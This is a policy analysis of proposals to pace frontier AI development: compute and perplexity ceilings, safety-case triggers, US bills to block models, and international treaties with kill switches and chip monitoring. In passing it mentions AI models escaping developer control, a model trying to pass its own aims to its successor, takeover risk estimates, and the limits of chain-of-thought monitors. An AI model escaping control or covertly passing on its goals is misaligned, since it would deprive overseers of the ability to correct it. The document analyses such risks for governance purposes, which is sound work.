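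The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) criticizes the 14-day wait with a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If six more generations of Anthropic's models come between the start of full recursive self-improvement and the loss of human control, the waits would total 84 days. Häggström considers even this optimistic and would like the company to stop altogether. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait on its own, since he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it.

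The same calculation for a 90-day wait gives 540 days, or about eighteen months, which is several times Lifland's estimate. Häggström assumes that nothing improves during a wait. In practice, people and older models would continue the research, so his method gives a rough upper limit on what a wait can achieve.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a short article by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, came out on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Altman and Brockman argue that an AI vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, even if it is perfectly aligned. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient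 safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

Altman and Brockman want to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, testers take a sample that the model has not seen and note the probability p that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average of

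−log p

over all the tokens in the sample. It is the same quantity as the loss that scaling laws predict, and a lower score means better predictions. A ceiling on capability is therefore a minimum score, and raising the ceiling means lowering the minimum.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own scores on 22 November. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a later model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the later model. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, or at about 50%. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI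 Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI doesn't know what those abilities will be and may not be testing for them. Anyone choosing a first limit would therefore have to guess what abilities models just beyond it would have.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and a milestone they must reach before exceeding it, and later on a series of further limits. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This resembles a scaling schedule more closely than anything in Amodei's essays, but it has no dates. Nobody needs a power to delay the next step, because developers can't take it until they reach the milestone. The limit also has no expiry date, so it would be permanent if the milestone proved impossible.

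Much therefore depends on the milestone, which OpenAI has left vague. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that the proposal does not define the milestone, specify how to measure it or name anyone to verify it. Altman and Brockman's article a week later did not settle these matters. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they do not say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that broke it. They rely on standards shared between companies and give governments no specific role. Amodei wants this decided by law, though he welcomed the publication of the perplexity figures.

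When a better algorithm produces a stronger model from the same compute, the perplexity score usually improves while the FLOP count stays the same. A ceiling based on perplexity would therefore limit some of the progress that a fixed compute ceiling allows.

Perplexity measures only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they were almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length. A limit set in 2023 a little below GPT-4's score might have allowed all of that progress. Scores are also hard to compare between companies because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. OpenAI calculated its figures on samples from its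 own private code, so outsiders can't check them.

### Limits on research compute

The AI Futures Project would rather limit the resources used to make models more capable. Its August post proposed that a company spend at least 70% of its compute on serving customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Raising the customer share to 100% would amount to a pause. The government would test the companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares if capabilities were still rising too fast.

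Safety research and capabilities research overlap, so a company could label one as the other. To discourage this, AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that did capabilities research there would then pay the full cost of work that its competitors could use. The safety minimum would start at about 5% while regulators worked out the rules, then rise. Companies could also cheat on the customer share, for instance by having an outside firm generate training data with their models and then buying that data. AI Futures Project therefore proposes banning them from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data.

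In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a simpler limit, which would cap capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute. In its example, a company starts with 64% of its compute going to capabilities research and 19% to customers. The company would log and classify every job on its chips, convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. Work that improves capabilities would count towards the cap even if it also improved safety.

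Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that starting the cap in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration of AI progress) by a year. They are not very confident in any detail of the plan, and they think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. They argue that governments should use the year to set up something more durable.

A cap on research compute also slows the search for better algorithms, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. A ceiling on training runs leaves that search mostly unaffected. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) includes this dependence on compute in a model of AI time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. The paper acknowledges that this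 assumption is contestable. The assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers keep finding better algorithms at an increasing rate without needing more hardware.

However, a percentage cap lowers the amount of research compute only once and does not slow its growth afterwards. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of about 4.3. If the company's total compute then quadruples every year, its research compute is back to the old amount after

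log 4.3 / log 4 ≈ 1.05 years.

This is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate, though the match may be a coincidence because they estimate the delay to an event, while this calculation measures only the quantity of compute. It does show that the compute allowed under this type of cap grows as fast as companies buy chips, so a regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold research back for longer.

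Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a fixed limit on research compute spending, set at either zero or 10% of its level at the end of 2026. The limit would stay the same however many chips a company bought, and somebody would have to decide when to raise it. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, proposes caps that rise over time at a rate the authorities can change. The proposal combines a hard cap on total research compute, a tax below that cap that grows with use, and a separate cap on individual training runs to make evasion harder. The authorities could then slow the next increase without stopping it, and would not have to guess exactly when a pause would be most useful.

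Limits based on a model's age raise a similar choice. AI Futures Project suggested in August that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier, a much longer wait than Amodei's. Westover mentions a six-month wait, or a ban on using any model made after January 2026. Under the nine-month rule, companies could keep moving to better models after the delay, while the ban would limit them to models made by January 2026 until someone lifted it.

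An age limit allows faster progress at first than the minimum shares do, but slows it more later, when AI does most of the research. The age limit also has less effect if recursive self-improvement turns out to be weak, so people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development may find it easier to accept.

All these measures would apply only to American companies, at least at first. AI Futures estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. The 15% cap could therefore use up most of that estimated lead. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would require an agreement with China.

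### What should trigger a delay

Amodei and AI Futures disagree most about what should trigger a pause or slowdown. A developer stops under Amodei's checkpoints when its safeguards are not good enough for the capabilities its model has reached, while AI Futures' compute limits require it to slow down whatever anyone thinks of its safeguards.

Westover argues against what he calls safety-case-based pacing, in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape control, and must halt development until it has answered their objections. He objects mainly that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while the company pressed them to approve, and he expects them to give in, leaving companies to continue as before with official approval.

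If Westover is right, even a trigger based on a missing safety case might not have stopped Astra's release, because OpenAI would have written something and an auditor might well have accepted it. Similarly, Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that a company could easily game the risk reports Amodei wants to require, and that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as the real one.

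Westover also thinks that safety cases come into play too late. Thieves can steal discoveries from a company with poor security long before it has a dangerous model to release. A company that waits for danger to appear may not stop in time, because stopping may be harder than it expects. Other countries are also more likely to believe a company is serious if it makes sacrifices to slow down now than if it promises to stop later. If failing a test means a halt, companies have a reason to run fewer tests in which a model might misbehave.

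AI Futures Project itself has made some of the best arguments for Amodei's approach. In August, it called a limit on risk its best guess at the ideal system, provided that regulators could run it well. A fixed compute share gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, whereas a safety-case rule can save the delay for later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. A safety-case rule also gives developers a reason to fix particular problems. A company that catches a model trying to pass on its own aims to its successor should withdraw that model, but a lower compute budget would not make the company do so.

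The August post gives an example of a risk limit: each company may run a 1% chance per month that AI permanently takes power away from humanity. If three companies each ran that risk, the total would reach 40% in about seventeen months. The group thought the risk without any slowdown might be 75%. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The limit depends on auditors being able to tell whether a company's monthly risk is 1% or 5%, and they have no established way to do this.

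For the next year or two, Westover has the better argument, because auditors can already count chip-hours, while the science that safety cases need does not yet exist. But a compute limit doesn't show when it is safe to raise it, so a government that began with one would still need a way to judge safety before letting research speed up again. It could keep the limit by default and raise it only for a convincing safety case, though pressure on the auditors would remain a problem.

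Other critics fear the regulator more than the companies. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office", after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Le Pogam complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to write the rules and then shut out newcomers.

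Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process so that officials cannot block models through arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still give the government the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own products.

A uniform compute cap gives officials less room to favour or punish particular companies, and it is easier to prove that a company broke a numerical limit than that an auditor was biased. But someone must still decide which computing jobs count as capabilities research, which Larsen and Dean admit they cannot define precisely. If a company trains a model to find bugs in its own code and then uses the result in its next product, an auditor could reasonably classify the work either way.

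## Powers to hold back a model in bills before the US Congress

Federal officials held back several AI models in 2026 without a law written for that purpose. Export controls that shut off two Anthropic models lasted from 12 to 30 June, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress sees that approval as formalizing a practice of government sign-off. An executive order provides for federal review of frontier models before release, but companies take part voluntarily. Senators told the administration in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) that a rigorous and predictable process would need a statute.

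Four draft statutes were circulating by early December. Each would create a power to stop individual models, but they differ over who would hold it and how much that person would have to prove. None sets a ceiling on training compute or capability, or dates for raising one, so none contains a scaling schedule.

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy wrote the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill with the same name. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she proposed in the summer with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Anthropic has privately shown lawmakers its own draft.

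| Draft | Who can block a model | At what stage | On what grounds | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Commerce Secretary | Release, with testing before internal use as well | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | A model that has passed its tests can probably go ahead |
| MONITOR | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Release | The regulator has not approved it | The model stays unreleased |
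| FRONTIER (July text) | Commerce Secretary | Development, internal use or release | Imminent catastrophic risk | The model goes ahead, and any existing order lapses |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release or use | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or of damage above $1 billion | The model goes ahead |

### Approval before release, or a court order

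MONITOR would create what *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls a full licensing regime. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and private, independent verification organizations would evaluate it. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had already argued in September for putting independent monitors inside AI companies.

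Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically review each large developer and would have 72 hours to tell the department about any imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists. The department could then ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, DC to suspend the model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the department could not suspend the model itself, and that no other agency or official could act. Developers could pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on what the evaluators found.

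The judge would need to see a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that none of the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed did that much harm. The test concerns future harm, so this record would not defeat an application, but it would give the department little evidence to show a judge.

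If a model's test results were inconclusive, as they were for OpenAI's Astra, a regulator under MONITOR could withhold approval until better results came in. Anthropic's draft would probably leave the model on sale.

Requiring approval in advance also has drawbacks. An understaffed regulator would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones, and an administration could use the licence to punish a company it disliked. Anthropic has some reason to worry about this because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced the June suspension. A court gives a company an independent hearing before it loses anything. Still, Anthropic would be one of the few companies bound by the rules it has drafted. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER.

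In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. The negotiators were also debating a role for federal courts when the government wants to block a release, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan. A duty to show reasonable precautions puts the burden of proof on the developer, while a court application would presumably put it on the government. A bill with both could therefore require a company to justify its precautions and still leave officials unable to stop a release quickly.

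### Emergency orders that lapse

FRONTIER takes a middle course by letting the government act first and justify its action afterwards. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets out the procedure in detail. It defines catastrophic risk much as Anthropic's draft does, with the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

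The Commerce Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary view that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, not a technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip that step if the danger is too imminent to wait. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days.

To hold the model back for longer, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding based on current facts. Keeping a model off the market for a year would therefore take a final order and at least three renewals. The July text doesn't limit how many times the power can be used or set a final end date, so an order could in principle continue indefinitely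 if the Secretary kept renewing it with new findings.

The deadlines are tight for the government. A developer has ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary then has 30 days to rule. If both use all their time, the ruling comes on day 40, and the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the developer can proceed. The department could issue a second provisional order against similar conduct only if the facts were materially different.

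At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But the Secretary also decides the outcome or appoints the officer who conducts the hearing. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional claims. A developer can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

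An order against one model would normally extend to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs or weights, so a developer could not evade it by distilling the banned model into a new one. The procedure would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could therefore not make informal requests like those OpenAI received over GPT-5.6 if they did so because of such a risk and backed the requests with any threat of compulsion. Breaking an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

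*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan's revision of the bill would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. The July text overrode state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting more broadly. The revision would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The revision still lets the government block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues note that it sets no binding federal safety standards for models to meet.

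### A limit on growth without a timetable

Of these bills, SAFE comes closest to a scaling schedule. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to "specify ... and adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The bounds could instead apply to the inputs to model development, presumably including compute. CAISI could also require a stated level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

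A limit on the rate of growth acts as a rising ceiling. If a company trained a model with 10^27 FLOP in 2028 and CAISI limited it to fourfold growth a year, its limits would match the hypothetical schedule used earlier. CAISI could slow the next step by lowering the permitted rate. But each company's ceiling would depend on its own last model, whereas a scaling schedule sets one ceiling for the whole industry. If every company had to grow at the same rate, the leader could stay ahead indefinitely.

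Someone would also have to decide how large a jump a company may make after skipping a year. Under a catch-up rule, unused growth accumulates, so the company could make a sixteenfold jump, whereas a shift rule limits growth from one model to the next, so the jump could be only fourfold. Because the bill lets an agency set the numbers, companies might challenge the clause in court for delegating too much of Congress's power.

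The rest of SAFE is stricter than the other drafts. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. States could adopt stronger protections. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the bill became law. Jacobs says these orders are meant to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the bill passed in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028, by which time several more generations of models could be in use.

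FRONTIER sets a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, above which a model counts as frontier. A Commerce Department official could raise the threshold with at least 180 days' notice, and would have to consider doing so every two years. Raising it would free smaller models from testing and disclosure duties. The official could not lower it, even if better algorithms made smaller models dangerous. An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

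Some other bills would stop development outright. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks. The pause has no end date, so opponents of AI could prolong it by blocking the agency. The planned AI Kill Switch Act, from Representative Ted Lieu, would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents, which would be too late to prevent those incidents.

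None of these bills is likely to become law soon. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any that haven't passed by early January 2027. Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, and Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours thinks an AI bill could probably get them. But Trump has suggested he would not sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so Democrats would need at least eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives. Wiblin expects that to require weakening the rules or another shock at least as great as the attack on Hugging Face.

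### Merger review and the second request

Amodei's proposed waiting period, which an agency could lengthen, has precedents in American merger and chemicals law. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait 30 days before completing it (15 days for a cash tender offer). If neither agency acts in that time, the companies may merge. The size threshold rises most years and is now above $130 million for most deals.

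Either agency can extend the wait by demanding more documents and data, which is called a second request. The statute leaves this to the agency's discretion, so the agency needs no particular evidence of harm. The companies must then wait until 30 days after they have substantially complied (10 days for a cash tender offer). The agency can extend the wait only once. After that, only a court can extend it, and only if the companies have failed to supply what the agency asked for. To stop the merger, the agency must persuade a federal judge to grant an injunction.

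The agencies rarely use this power. In fiscal year 2022, they received notice of 3,152 deals and issued second requests in 47, or about 1.5%. The law firm Dechert, which tracks major merger investigations, has found that they typically take close to a year from announcement to outcome, far longer than the two 30-day periods combined.

Much of that time is spent gathering documents, which can run to millions of pages. The companies agree to most of the remaining delay. A buyer can withdraw its notice and file again, which gives the agency a new 30 days and may avoid a second request. Companies under investigation also often sign timing agreements, promising not to close the deal for 60 to 90 days after they comply with the second request. They agree because an agency that runs out of time is likely to sue, and they want a chance to persuade it not to.

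Deadlines still limit what an agency can do without the companies' consent. In 2021, when the FTC could not finish reviewing a surge of mergers in time, it began sending companies letters warning that its investigations remained open and that they would close their deals at their own risk, but it could not make them wait. After a much longer investigation, the FTC asked a judge in June 2023 to halt Microsoft's takeover of the games company Activision Blizzard, about seventeen months after Microsoft announced the deal. The judge refused in July, and the companies completed the merger in October, after British regulators had agreed to it.

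A single extension followed by a lawsuit would suit an AI scaling step if the government could gather its evidence within the extra time and courts could judge that evidence. It would be less suitable when the science is unsettled, because the ceiling would rise whenever the evidence was inconclusive. Antitrust agencies can also sue to break up a completed merger, but a government could not recall a dangerous model once its weights had spread.

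### New chemicals and the missed deadline

The Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it manufactures a new chemical. The EPA can extend the review for good cause one or more times, by up to 90 days in total. It must publish its reasons, and the company can challenge an extension in court. On paper, a review should end within 180 days.

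Until 2016, a manufacturer could begin producing a new chemical if the EPA took no action by the end of the review period, just as companies can merge if the regulator does not act in time. Congress reversed this in the Lautenberg Act. The EPA must now decide whether each new chemical is likely to present an unreasonable risk before the company can start production. If the agency lacks the information to judge, it must issue an order that restricts or prohibits the chemical until it knows more.

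If the EPA misses its deadline, it normally has to refund the company's fee, which it set at $37,000 for a standard notice in 2024. The EPA must still reach a decision, and the company has to wait for it, however long it takes.

Reviews have usually run past the deadline. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that from 2017 to 2022 the EPA usually finished fewer than one in ten new chemical reviews within 90 days. It partly blamed poor workforce planning. Companies often agree to pause the review period while they supply more data or negotiate conditions, so a review can last well beyond 180 days without formally breaking the limit. They have little choice, because the EPA may issue a restrictive order if they insist on a prompt answer.

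If raising an AI ceiling required an agency's approval, a cap on extensions would do little to prevent indefinite delay unless the agency faced a stronger penalty than a refund for missing the deadline. The chemicals law shows that a legislature can keep the same 90-day deadline and reverse its effect by changing what happens when it passes. But a late decision on an industry-wide ceiling would hold up every developer at once, whereas a late chemical review holds up one company's product, so developers would press much harder for a long-stop date.

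## Changing thresholds under a treaty

Congress can change an American threshold by passing a law, and an agency can often change one by issuing a rule. A threshold that binds both the United States and China can change only in ways that both governments accepted beforehand. Several groups have drafted treaties or plans for limiting AI training internationally, but no government has adopted one.

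### Where the drafts set their limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the strictest of the detailed drafts. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to hand over their code and data and use only techniques on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP, about a week's work for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, would not need permission.

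Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Under the draft, people could keep using these models but could not add more than 10^23 FLOP of training. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, which most proposals for a compute ceiling do not.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty with a reporting threshold instead of a ceiling. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and evaluate every model above it during training. If they found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause. Models that kept passing the evaluations could grow without limit.

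The third plan, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), is a year-by-year story of what the group would like governments to do, with superintelligence arriving in 2040 instead of 2030. In it, the United States and China inspect each other's data centres and set a joint ceiling on AI capability. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that from the early 2030s both countries raise the ceiling "at the same rate at the same time". This is close to a scaling schedule, except that the governments choose the pace as they go.

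Scholefield and colleagues review other proposals, whose lowest thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000, from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The proposal with the lowest figure would have governments meet in Geneva every year to review the threshold. Another draft would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10^23 FLOP, and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Who can move a threshold

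Under MIRI's draft, a technical body would propose changes to the thresholds, and an Executive Council would oversee that body. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries could join the treaty and recommend changes, but they would have no vote unless the council admitted them as members.

The head of the technical body can also change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless every council member approves it. Scher and colleagues present the consensus requirement as a protection against pressure to relax the limits. It prevents either country from raising them alone, but it also allows either to block a reduction.

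That matters because algorithms keep improving. If they improve threefold a year, as the draft cites, a run of 10^24 FLOP would after two years match a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. That is about twice the size of the run that produced DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. The ban on research should slow these improvements. If it fails and one government refuses to lower the ceiling, the threshold returns to its old level on day 31.

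The Conditional AI Safety Treaty lets the safety institutes specify and revise the threshold. Its recommended provisions contain no voting rule, so it is unclear what would happen if the American institute judged a Chinese model too dangerous and the Chinese institute disagreed. The states themselves carry out any pause.

Plan A has no formal procedure either. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use. Chinese regulators see no problem, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents threaten each other until China agrees. In general, the countries ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique that quotes this passage, objects that countries sign agreements to avoid settling each dispute by raw power. It suggests that the gap may be deliberate, because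 any tie-breaking rule acceptable to the US would tend to be unacceptable to China.

One of the scenario's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. The author argued that even muddling through case by case would improve on the present situation if each side could see what the other was doing. That is probably true, but a government deciding whether to join would want to know how it could lose a dispute. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* adds that Plan A gives America China's command over industry and gives China America's openness to auditors.

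### How a pause ends

MIRI's treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, experts agree on methods that would work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. These conditions appear only in the commentary, and the treaty leaves the decision to the council. The council acts only by consensus, so either the United States or China can keep the halt in place for as long as it wants. The technical body can also pause a single permitted run if monitoring finds worrying behaviour, until it considers the run safe.

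A pause under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would presumably end when the institutes were satisfied, though the recommendations don't specify this. The recommendations do allow the institutes to demand a safety case, but Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge, citing the UK's institute, that evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. The length of a pause would therefore depend on how much uncertainty the institutes would accept.

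In Plan A, the two countries stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s, when AI has reached roughly the level of the best human experts. They then use this AI, in closely guarded data centres, to work on alignment. Around 2040, when they are confident they have succeeded, they hand some powers of government to AI and allow progress towards superintelligence.

Alexander argues against waiting much longer than that, partly because arms agreements break down. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia suspended it, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, by his count. He adds that better chips and algorithms would make it easier to train a dangerous model in secret. He thinks the countries have a decade or two to get what they want from the deal.

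MIRI expects the halt might have to last decades and warns that even five years may be too short. MIRI and Plan A agree on most of the dangers but weigh them differently. Plan A's timetable ends too soon if alignment takes thirty years. If a treaty can hold for only fifteen years, MIRI's halt ends before the alignment work is done, and whoever leaves first starts with a large stock of chips.

### Leaving with the chips

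Compute overhang is a greater risk under a treaty than after a domestic delay. A shift rule can keep the next ceiling low at home, but a country that leaves a treaty can use every chip it accumulated during the pause. With 100,000 H100 chips running together at half their maximum speed, it would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about six hours and reach 10^27 in under eight months.

MIRI's draft requires a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that year, the country must destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or move them to places the council controls. A country that leaves and works towards superintelligence can still face "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks on data centres to military strikes. A government that wanted to race would have little reason to give notice or surrender its chips, so the rule depends on the threat of force.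 Scher and colleagues concede that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

They therefore list stronger options that the draft leaves out. Each country could hold a kill switch that permanently disables the other's chips, or chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working. Plan A includes some of these. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), a summary of an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, if the deal broke down, all computing capacity added since it began would be destroyed. Rivals would use kill switches, or each country would build its new data centres where the other could destroy them without starting a war. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

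This removes much of the gain from leaving, but it also lets each country wreck a large part of the other's economy. The critique of Plan A points out that China might do this for reasons unrelated to AI safety if its economy relied less on AI chips than America's did. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect incoming missiles. A dangerous advance in AI might be visible only to experts who disagree about it, so a country could lose its data centres because of a mistake or a bluff.

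Governments could also keep the stock of chips small. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find that four include kill switches but only two, one of them MIRI's, would cap chip production. A cap slows the build-up without threatening anyone, though it also limits the ordinary use of AI that both plans want to preserve. Dismantling chip factories would go furthest. MIRI estimates that a country starting from nothing might need a decade or more to rebuild, but its proposal lets existing chips remain as a political compromise.

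None of these measures applies to chips that inspectors never find. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to be the first part of enforcement to fail as smaller clusters become dangerous. They cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of all chips, which would leave about 300,000 unlocated on Epoch AI's count.

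The group calculates that a secret project with the missing chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In Plan A, the monitored projects keep advancing, so a hidden one falls behind. Under MIRI's halt, the most capable permitted AI stops improving, so a hidden project could overtake it much sooner. This weakness of a long halt makes the research ban essential to MIRI's plan, because the ban would at least deny a hidden project new algorithms from outside.

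### Moving dates by vote in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that countries can keep changing a shared timetable without renegotiating the treaty. The original schedule tightened in steps. It froze developed countries' consumption of the main CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, then cut it to 20% below 1986 levels from mid-1993 and 50% below from mid-1998.

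The 50% cut would take effect unless the parties voted otherwise in light of scientific assessments. Delaying it required the support of two-thirds of the countries voting, and those countries had to account for two-thirds of the parties' consumption. Either a few large users or many small ones could therefore block a delay. The parties never used this power, because worsening evidence about the ozone layer soon persuaded them to move faster.

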